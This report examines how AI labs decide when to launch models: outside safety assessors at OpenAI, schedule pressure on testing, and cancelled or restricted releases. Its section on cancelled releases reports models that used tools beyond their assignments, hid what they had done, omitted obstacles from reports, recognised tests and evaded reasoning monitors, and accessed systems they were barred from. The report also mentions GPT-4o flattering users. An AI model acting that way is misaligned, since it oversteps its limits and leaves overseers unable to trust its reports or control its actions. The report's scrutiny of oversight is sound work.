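- Apollo Research is assigning six people for four months to find out whether models secretly work against their developers. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.
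- METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, using samples of the model's work from training and tests. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to check OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. It gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only staff use, and can read their unedited reasoning.
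- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is to help find problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He also concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

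OpenAI controls much of what assessors from Transluce see. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce writes its own report and takes no payment for the pilot. It can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

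According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, they must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation. A worried tester outside the list therefore can't raise concerns with the assessors confidentially. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that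 no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The terms Transluce lists don't include a veto over launches, and nothing published about the other three suggests that they have one. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to the SSC, which also receives its full, unredacted findings. Because the SSC could halt a release over those findings, Transluce has a better route to stopping a launch than most employees do.

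The public would probably learn of a warning later, if at all. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which includes every model before its first release. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also means that OpenAI and the SSC could know about a serious objection to a launch while users see only the announcement. Transluce's six weeks began in early December 2026, so any launch before mid-January could come before it has finished.

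## Fixed launch dates and unfinished tests

A six-week test can affect a launch only if it finishes beforehand. Executives may choose the launch date while the model is still in training, and if training runs late, testing tends to be cut short because it comes last on the schedule. Anyone who then wants the full tests has to ask the company to accept a delay. NASA's shuttle managers faced similar schedule pressure.

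### How a date comes to be fixed

Some launch dates are tied to a company's own events, such as a developer conference. The company usually sets the event date months ahead, and moving it would mean rebooking a venue and disappointing guests, but it can hold the event without the model. In September 2026, OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its DevDay conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The pressure to launch in time for the conference may have been mild, because OpenAI had planned the release for October, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.

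A rival's announcement is harder to work around because the rival picks the day, and a company that wants to go first has to be ready the day before. A two-day delay can lose the company nearly as much publicity as a month's delay, so a request for two more days of testing is very hard to grant. The GPT-4o launch, described below, is the clearest case.

In a partner contract, both companies agree on the launch date. The partner may have planned its own product around the model, like the large customer in the Larkfield example, and the developer might owe compensation or lose the partner's business if the model is late. These contracts are usually confidential, and it is hard to find a documented case of a developer cutting short a frontier model's tests to meet one.

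In a funding round, a company and its investors agree on a timetable, and a new model can help justify the price. This may have hurried OpenAI's release of o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI was then trying to raise up to $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*, reported that Sam Altman wanted to release o1 almost as soon as it was trained, largely to show investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many teams under Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, thought o1 wasn't ready, and some staff thought it wasn't safe enough, but management overruled them. Almost three weeks after the launch, staff were still refining the model's responses, work they normally finish beforehand.

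The account of Altman's motive seems to rest on one anonymous source. OpenAI replied with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board's safety committee, who said that the release showed rigorous evaluation and that the company had delivered o1 safely. They were in a good position to know, but they were also defending a launch their committee had overseen. In the parts Fortune quoted, they did not address whether the funding round had influenced the date.

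A stock market listing could create similar pressure for longer. The company and its banks choose the timetable, subject to the regulator's review, and a late model might lower the share price. Documented cases of this are also hard to find. A listing can also make executives more careful. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety and other matters days after it filed for an IPO in June. At such a time, a launch that harmed users could worry investors more than a delay.

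### What a lost week of testing is worth

Suppose a company plans to test a model for four weeks before a fixed launch date, but training finishes three weeks late, leaving only one week for testing. If the model has a serious flaw and each week of testing has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, the original plan had a 59% chance of catching the flaw (1 − 0.8⁴). One week has only a 20% chance. The delay has reduced the chance of finding the flaw by about two thirds, although nobody at the company decided that the model needed less testing.

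The head of testing asks for a second week, which would raise the chance of detecting a serious flaw by 16 percentage points, from 20% to 36% (1 − 0.8²). Suppose 10% of such models have a serious flaw, and releasing a flawed one causes $2 billion of harm. The second week would then reduce expected harm by 0.10 × 0.16 × $2 billion = $32 million. If waiting costs the company $20 million, the delay is worthwhile.

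However, much of that harm would fall on users and on people who never used the product. If the company bears a quarter of it, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, the second week is worth only $8 million to the company, so it launches on time even if its executives estimated the risk correctly. The company would gain from waiting only if it bore more than 62.5% of the harm (20 divided by 32).

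The same calculation works for each week of the original plan:

| Week of testing | Chance of having found the flaw by the end of it | Value of that week to everyone | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | $40 million | $10 million |
| Second | 36% | $32 million | $8 million |
| Third | 49% | $25.6 million | $6.4 million |
| Fourth | 59% | $20.5 million | $5.1 million |

To society, each of the four weeks of testing is worth the $20 million that a week's delay costs, though the fourth barely is. A fifth would be worth about $16 million, so the original plan of four weeks was about right. To the company, none of the four weeks is worth $20 million. It was still willing to plan them because testing before the launch date doesn't delay the launch. After training slipped, three of those weeks would have required delaying the launch, at $20 million each.

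Real testing is less regular than this. Testers may find the obvious flaws first, which would make later weeks less valuable. But some tests, such as a trial with human participants, can't be done in a week, so testers with only a week have no chance of finding certain flaws.

### GPT-4o and the day before Google I/O

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could handle text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google was due to present new AI features at its I/O developer conference. Sources told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI knew this and chose the date to draw attention away from Google. The launch was also OpenAI's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework.

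*The Washington Post* described the preparations that July, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three anonymous people familiar with the launch told the *Post* that OpenAI's leaders had set a May date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before those tests had begun. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

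Testers evaluated GPT-4o in a single week, despite complaints from employees. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. A source told Fortune that the safety teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day, and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. If the source is right, safety staff could sometimes delay a launch by appealing informally to Murati, but this failed when the date depended on a rival.

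A representative of the preparedness team gave the *Post* a milder account. In April, he had discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, his team held practice runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team did not want to repeat the experience.

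The fallback was a sensible precaution because it made a bad test result much easier to act on. OpenAI could have withheld the version that failed and still kept its launch date, event and party. But the fallback would have helped only if the testers found the problem within the week.

The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results. The group therefore had to quickly advise leaders who had already chosen the launch date.

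OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the *Post* that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had initially withheld some audio and visual features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in the future. OpenAI also told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That claim is hard to reconcile with the sources' account that Google's conference had largely dictated the launch date.

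The accounts differ on whether the tests were finished. The preparedness representative said they were. Fortune's sources said staff had not entirely concluded or verified the safety testing by launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts could be true if the testers completed every test but had no time to check the results.

One source told Fortune that after GPT-4o launched, a safety researcher found it might be a "high" risk for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated that risk "medium" and had said it would not release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that its original rating was right. The public evidence doesn't settle who was correct. If the result had arrived before the May 13 launch, OpenAI would have had to resolve the disagreement before releasing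 the model.

Critics of the launch often cite two former employees. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, so he is unlikely to have seen the GPT-4o tests himself, but his remark suggests that the problem was not new.

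### What the lawsuits allege about GPT-4o

Later lawsuits against OpenAI make stronger claims about the launch, though these are allegations, not court findings. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued the company that August. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch up to May 13 after learning of Google's date. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

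The family's lawyer told Time that OpenAI tested for a week instead of months because it wanted to beat Google. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in another case, repeats the claims that Altman overruled his safety team and that the company compressed months of tests into a week.

This repetition adds little evidence, because the Raine complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports" and reuses the *Post*'s quotation about the party. The claim about Altman would be new and important, because in Fortune's account Murati refused the extra time. She may have been passing on his decision. Emails from that spring could show who set the date and who asked to move it, but the complaint cites none for this claim.

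In the complaint, the family also questions the tests themselves, citing the GPT-5 system card from August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% in conversations with several rounds. The family infers that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single-message tests before the 2024 launch.

If that inference is right, three more weeks of the same tests would probably not have exposed the weakness. The hurried evaluations the *Post* described tested for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and might have missed it even with a month to run. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to test longer conversations with people in distress. The 20% chance in the invented example applies only if the tests cover the type of problem the model has.

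### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between pairs of answers. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees. According to Fortune (2025), he told them to put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Sun (2025) relayed a report in The Verge that the company had scheduled the model for later in December, then moved it up to December 9. Executives overruled some employees who asked for a delay to improve the model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

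The *Journal* did not connect that request to safety tests, and the employees may have wanted a faster model or better answers. Executives overruled them, which shows that they put the date ahead of some staff members' judgment of the product. This is weaker evidence of rushed safety testing than the pleas for testing time before GPT-4o.

OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Google's Gemini 3, saying that the company develops several releases at once (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. She told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, which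 suggests that a working version existed before the code red. Simo added that OpenAI releases a model only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

Her account and The Verge's are compatible, since a company can work on a model for many months and still bring the launch forward by a week or two. The time testers had with the final version and any tests they dropped or shortened matter more for safety, but neither account gives those details.

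GPT-5.2 had a defect that more time might have fixed. Altman later said that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He blamed the decision to put limited resources into coding and reasoning, and did not blame the launch date. This gives some support to the employees who wanted a better model, though the defect was in writing quality, not safety.

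Altman's memo also asked staff to use the extra resources to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o flatter its users earlier that year. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing. A team with a few weeks to climb a popularity ranking may still be tempted to skip the review, because flattery can raise the score.

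### Dates and tests in 2026

In the best documented case from 2026, the pressure on the release date came from the US government. The Information reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff in June that GPT-5.6 would first go to a small group of partners because the government had asked for a staggered release. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. He thought cooperating was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

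A rival's conference gives a company a reason to launch early, whereas this request delayed general release. A company also can't ignore the request as easily as a complaint from its own testers. The delay could have allowed more testing, but approving customers only determines who gets a model and doesn't complete any tests.

The evidence that OpenAI rushed tests in 2026 is weaker. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October, alleging among other things that it hurried from one release to the next without enough safety testing. The suits are separate, but they share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

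OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra's safeguards two days before the launch. The launch date may have been fixed, or OpenAI may have already done enough testing and continued as a precaution. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether a bad result the day before would have stopped the launch.

### The case for deadlines

Deadlines can help people concentrate. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted a "focusing effort" on one topic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). A date also helps testers plan. The GPT-4o team could rehearse and book its evaluators because it knew roughly when the model would arrive. Without a deadline, developers might keep changing the model, and testers would have to keep repeating their work.

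Developers can also recover some of the lost time by testing during training. In the invented example, suppose testers spend the three weeks of delay on unfinished versions, and each week has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, half the weekly chance with the final version. If they then spend one week on the final version, their total chance of finding the flaw is 42% (1 − 0.9³ × 0.8). That is well below the 59% from four weeks on the final version, but about twice the 20% from the last week alone.

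Testing early versions can reveal only the flaws they share with the final one. A late change in training, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, can introduce a fault after the early tests have passed. The fallback plan for GPT-4o avoided this problem because OpenAI would have released the same earlier version that its staff had tested.

A rival's release can make waiting less valuable, because attackers may use the rival's model instead. If half of the $2 billion of harm would happen anyway, the second week of testing is worth $16 million to everyone combined, less than the $20 million cost of delay. The company would then be right to launch even if it cared about the public as much as about itself.

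The argument depends on the order of the launches. Gemini 3 was already available when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so OpenAI could reasonably count it as part of the existing risk. In May 2024, OpenAI was trying to launch before Google, so it couldn't count Google's new products as a risk that people already faced. The argument is also weak when the risk is a fault in one company's own product, such as a chatbot that encourages its users' delusions, because another company's chatbot doesn't make that fault less harmful to those users.

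Delay can also keep people on a worse model. Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", including self-harm and emotional reliance. If so, each week of delay would have left ChatGPT's users with weaker protection. But the company needs finished tests to know that the new model is safer, so this argument supports testing early more than it supports launching without the results.

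A company could keep most of the benefits of a deadline by setting the launch date relative to the end of training. In the invented example, a rule requiring at least four weeks between the end of training and release would have delayed the launch by three weeks when training ran late. Executives could still shorten the tests, but they would have to change the rule openly rather than let a training delay shorten the tests automatically.

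## Releases that were stopped, delayed or restricted

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model it had planned to launch in October, after testing it and disliking the results. Of the known cases in which a frontier lab withheld a model, this one looks most like a failed safety review. In most of the others, the company only delayed the model or limited who could use it.

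### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, the model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignments without asking permission. It also tried to hide what it had or had not done. Jain said it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of both problems, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

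Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If an agent deletes files without being asked and reports it, the user may be able to restore them, but if it conceals the deletion, the user may not find out until the backup is gone.

Jain gave the reasons for the cancellation but did not say who made the decision. It is not public whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended it, Sam Altman or a delegate ordered it, or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) demanded it. The chief executive or a delegate would normally decide after hearing from the SAG, but the thresholds in OpenAI's framework do not cover dishonesty. The SAG would have had a clearer role if GPT-6.1 Astra shared its predecessor's Critical rating for cyberattacks, because the safeguards for a model with that rating include its tendency to stay within its instructions.

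OpenAI has not said how much canceling GPT-6.1 Astra cost. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 versions of its Sol and Luna models the week before. It seems to have released another GPT-6.1 model in October, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum includes tests of whether Terra deceives users and respects warnings. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the addendum among its recent system cards but lists none for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot see how badly the canceled model did.

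The cancellation kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but it is unclear whether employees went on using it. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", Ray reported.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, outside experts mostly welcomed the decision and asked who would check future decisions. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it a small step and argued for enforceable rules led by governments.

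Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. His research suggests that tests of a single agent can miss what happens when many agents interact, so a model that passes OpenAI's tests might still overstep its instructions when working with other agents.

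### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards so far.

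According to the card's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. After both models did worse at resisting jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

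OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 partly for misreporting its work, then released two other models that had gotten worse in a similar way. There may have been good reasons for this, since GPT-6.2's decline may have been much smaller and GPT-6.1 also exceeded its instructions. But OpenAI may also have been less willing to cancel a second launch in two months. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the limit OpenAI used, to distinguish between these explanations.

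Mowshowitz thought that even equal scores were a bad sign, because a model that recognizes tests more often can behave better in them than in real use. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the cause. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 this way.

The approver is as hard to identify as the person who canceled GPT-6.1. OpenAI wrote in its assessment that "we determined" the models had reached the thresholds, but that wording does not show whether Altman made the go/no-go decision himself or what the SAG advised.

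### Mythos Preview and the spread of restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because the model could find serious security flaws in software and potentially exploit them. The partners, which included Apple, could use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Four months later, MacRumors (2026) still described access as limited to select companies.

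Anthropic's own staff found the danger, and the company wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had not required the restriction. Management therefore appears to have chosen it, though Anthropic did not say who made the final decision. The company gave up sales to the general public and promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4.7, which has weaker cyber abilities, to everyone and used it to test new safeguards.

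OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, but for a much shorter time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the August slowdown of work on Astra possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Astra launched on September 3 to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest cyber abilities restricted.

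Google also restricts its most capable cyber model to vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a market analysis, concludes that the three labs independently decided to withhold their strongest cyber versions and deliberately sell businesses slightly less capable ones. "Independently" may be too strong, since Anthropic acted months before OpenAI and the other labs could see how customers reacted. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said OpenAI's move echoed the Mythos release.

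A restriction of this kind costs the developer less than a cancellation, because it can still charge the selected customers, learn from their use and sell a weaker version to everyone else. But the restriction protects the public only if the selected organizations keep their access secure and fix the flaws they find before other developers release similar models.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

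On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He explained why in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Unlike the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the pause covers models Anthropic has not yet finished. It was still in force in early December.

The pause did Anthropic little harm at first because customers can keep using Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest publicly available models. That could change if OpenAI or Google releases something clearly better. Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and it now has outside shareholders who may ask why its rivals are selling newer models.

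### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model twice. In June, Altman postponed it until later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, since OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released.

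In the extra testing, OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker would, training the model further to make it as good as they could at biology and cyberattacks. Even then, it did not reach the High level in either area. The SAG reviewed this work and agreed, according to the model card. OpenAI released the weights on August 5 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

The second delay lasted 25 days from the announcement. OpenAI kept selling its other models during that time, so the delay probably cost it little, but developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines had to wait or choose a competitor's. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve the model, but there is no firm evidence for that, and the tests it later published match the reason Altman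 gave.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

AI labs held back language models before safety frameworks existed. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

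GPT-2 now looks harmless, and some researchers at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company had no competing product to protect and lost little by waiting. The restriction was also limited by other people's ability to build the same thing. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

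Anthropic's decision not to release the first version of Claude in 2022 was probably much more expensive. It trained the model that spring, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead. *Time* reported in 2024 that Amodei held the chatbot back partly because he feared setting off a race, and that this may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Nobody could have known the cost at the time, because no one had yet seen how popular a chatbot could be.

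Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published that month, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So a rival's launch was at least part of the reason the delay ended. This makes sense if Anthropic was waiting to avoid speeding up the race, but a company that is holding back a model to fix a fault should not release it just because a competitor has launched one.

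### Pauses in training

Pausing training is different from canceling a release. A pause delays work on a future model and may reduce the danger inside the company, but the company can still sell every model it has already built. A company can also cancel a launch while its next training run continues.

OpenAI paused some of its model development twice in 2026. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, and from September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pauses followed incidents in which models under development had accessed systems they were not supposed to access. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses.

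OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. If the pause covered that model, researchers would have had less time to correct its faults before October, making cancellation the simpler choice. It is not known whether this affected the decision.

Alongside the November pause on releases, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data) by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, and smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The length of a delay to a company's schedule can therefore be a poor measure of how much it improves safety.

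### Do the reviews work, or were these launches cheap to stop?

These cases are some evidence that safety reviews can change a launch. Seventeen months after OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, poor results on two behavior tests were enough to drop a more capable model. The open-weight delay led to specific experiments, and Mythos Preview stayed restricted for months although many customers would have paid for it.

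A more skeptical reading is that companies stop launches when they lose little by doing so, when a better model is nearly ready, or when outsiders are watching. For each case, the table shows what the company lost and what customers could use in the meantime.

| Case | What customers had instead | How long it lasted | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Smaller versions | About nine months | Small |
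| First Claude, 2022 | Nothing from Anthropic | About a year | Possibly billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, second delay, 2025 | OpenAI's other models | 25 days | Small |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 and older models | At least four months | Lost general sales, plus credits for partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Earlier OpenAI models | Under four weeks from the first notice | Probably a few weeks of sales at most |
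| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | Permanent | A few weeks of extra sales, plus the work already done |
| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Still in force in early December | Small at first, but may grow |

In nearly every case, the company had something else to offer. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been OpenAI's best model for about two to seven weeks, depending on when in October it launched, before GPT-6.2 replaced it. OpenAI's executives presumably knew in September that another model was coming.

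Whether a company cancels a launch can depend on how soon its next model will be ready. In an invented example, a new model would bring in $40 million a week more than the company's current model. Testers find a fault, and executives expect that launching anyway would cost the company $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If a better model will be ready five weeks after the planned launch, canceling costs $200 million, so the company cancels. If the better model is 40 weeks away, with the same fault and the same tests, canceling costs $1.6 billion, so the company launches.

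Companies also drop models for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI scrapped a model called Arrakis by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than expected, to the disappointment of some Microsoft executives, according to Fortune (2023), citing *The Information*. There is no sign that GPT-6.1 was commercially weak, and the safety explanation included specific faults. But a company with both safety and commercial reasons to cancel a model will usually prefer to announce the safety reason, because it makes the company look careful.

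Publicity can't explain every delay. Outsiders apparently knew nothing of the two that SSC chair Zico Kolter described at the trial, and Anthropic's 2022 decision got little attention when the company made it. Attention was high in September 2026, however, when OpenAI was facing questions from a senator and dozens of state attorneys general, and another misbehaving agent would have been very embarrassing.

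Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is the best counterexample to the skeptical reading, because the company had no other chatbot to sell. But Anthropic was young and had not yet built a business around its models, so it had no existing customers to disappoint. OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o, which went ahead on the planned date, is closer to a hard case for today's labs.

Anthropic's current pause may become a better test of the skeptical reading. That reading will be much harder to defend if a competitor gets well ahead and Anthropic still refuses general release because its filters are too weak. If Anthropic ends the pause soon after a rival's launch, it would help to know how much the filters had improved.

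### Who made these decisions

As far as the public knows, executives made most of these decisions. Amodei held back the first Claude and announced the pause of 2026. Altman announced the open-weight delays, and one of his managers explained the end of GPT-6.1. The SAG is named in the open-weight case, but it helped clear that release by agreeing that the model was below the High level.

These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone outside management can stop a launch that the chief executive wants. The two delays Kolter described don't show this either, because by his account management did not resist them.

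The US government asked for a staggered release of GPT-5.6, which came closer to an outside restriction. Altman chose to cooperate, so it is unknown what would have happened if he had refused.

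## Launch reviews that regulators and laws require

Since 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has required some technology companies to check new products for privacy risks. It does this through consent orders, which are binding settlements that usually last 20 years. The FTC often can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek large penalties from one that breaks an order. Google and Meta are under such orders, as is the social network X (formerly Twitter), which now belongs to the same group as xAI. Half of the six companies therefore have experience with compulsory reviews, though these cover users' data and not what a model might help someone do.

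### What Facebook agreed to

In 2019, the government accused Facebook (now Meta) of breaking a 2012 order, partly by misleading users about how much control they had over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and follow stricter rules. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires Facebook staff to carry out a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. They assess the risks, the safeguards and the notice to users, then record whether they approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

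Riskier products, including completely new ones, those for children, and those that use health or biometric data, need a longer report called a Privacy Review Statement. The report must list known safeguards that the company decided not to use, with a reason for each. If a team kept users' photos for a year when it could have deleted them after a week, an investigator could later read why. AI companies' system cards describe the safeguards a company adopted, but rarely the ones it considered and rejected.

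The order does not make the reviewers' verdict binding. It refers to a "decision or recommendation", so a manager could apparently launch a product that the reviewers had rejected, as long as the company documented it. In its analysis of the settlement, the law firm Kelley Drye (2019) concluded that the reviews slow down risky launches and open them to deliberation but don't forbid them. Facebook also has to describe only the reviewed products that it "ultimately implemented". A review that stopped a product might therefore leave no record, and canceled AI models are hard to study for the same reason.

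Several people and bodies watch over the process:

- Compliance officers run the privacy program. A board committee of independent directors approves them, and only that committee can remove them. The FTC (2019) pointed out that the chief executive cannot.
- The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the compliance officers each certify every quarter that the program meets the order's requirements, and certify once a year that the company is complying with the whole order.
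- An outside assessor examines the program every two years and reports to the FTC. The assessor also meets the board committee every quarter, partly without managers in the room.

Facebook chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must both approve. The assessor's findings must not rely primarily on what managers say. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, which relied mainly on the company's own answers, would probably not have met that standard.

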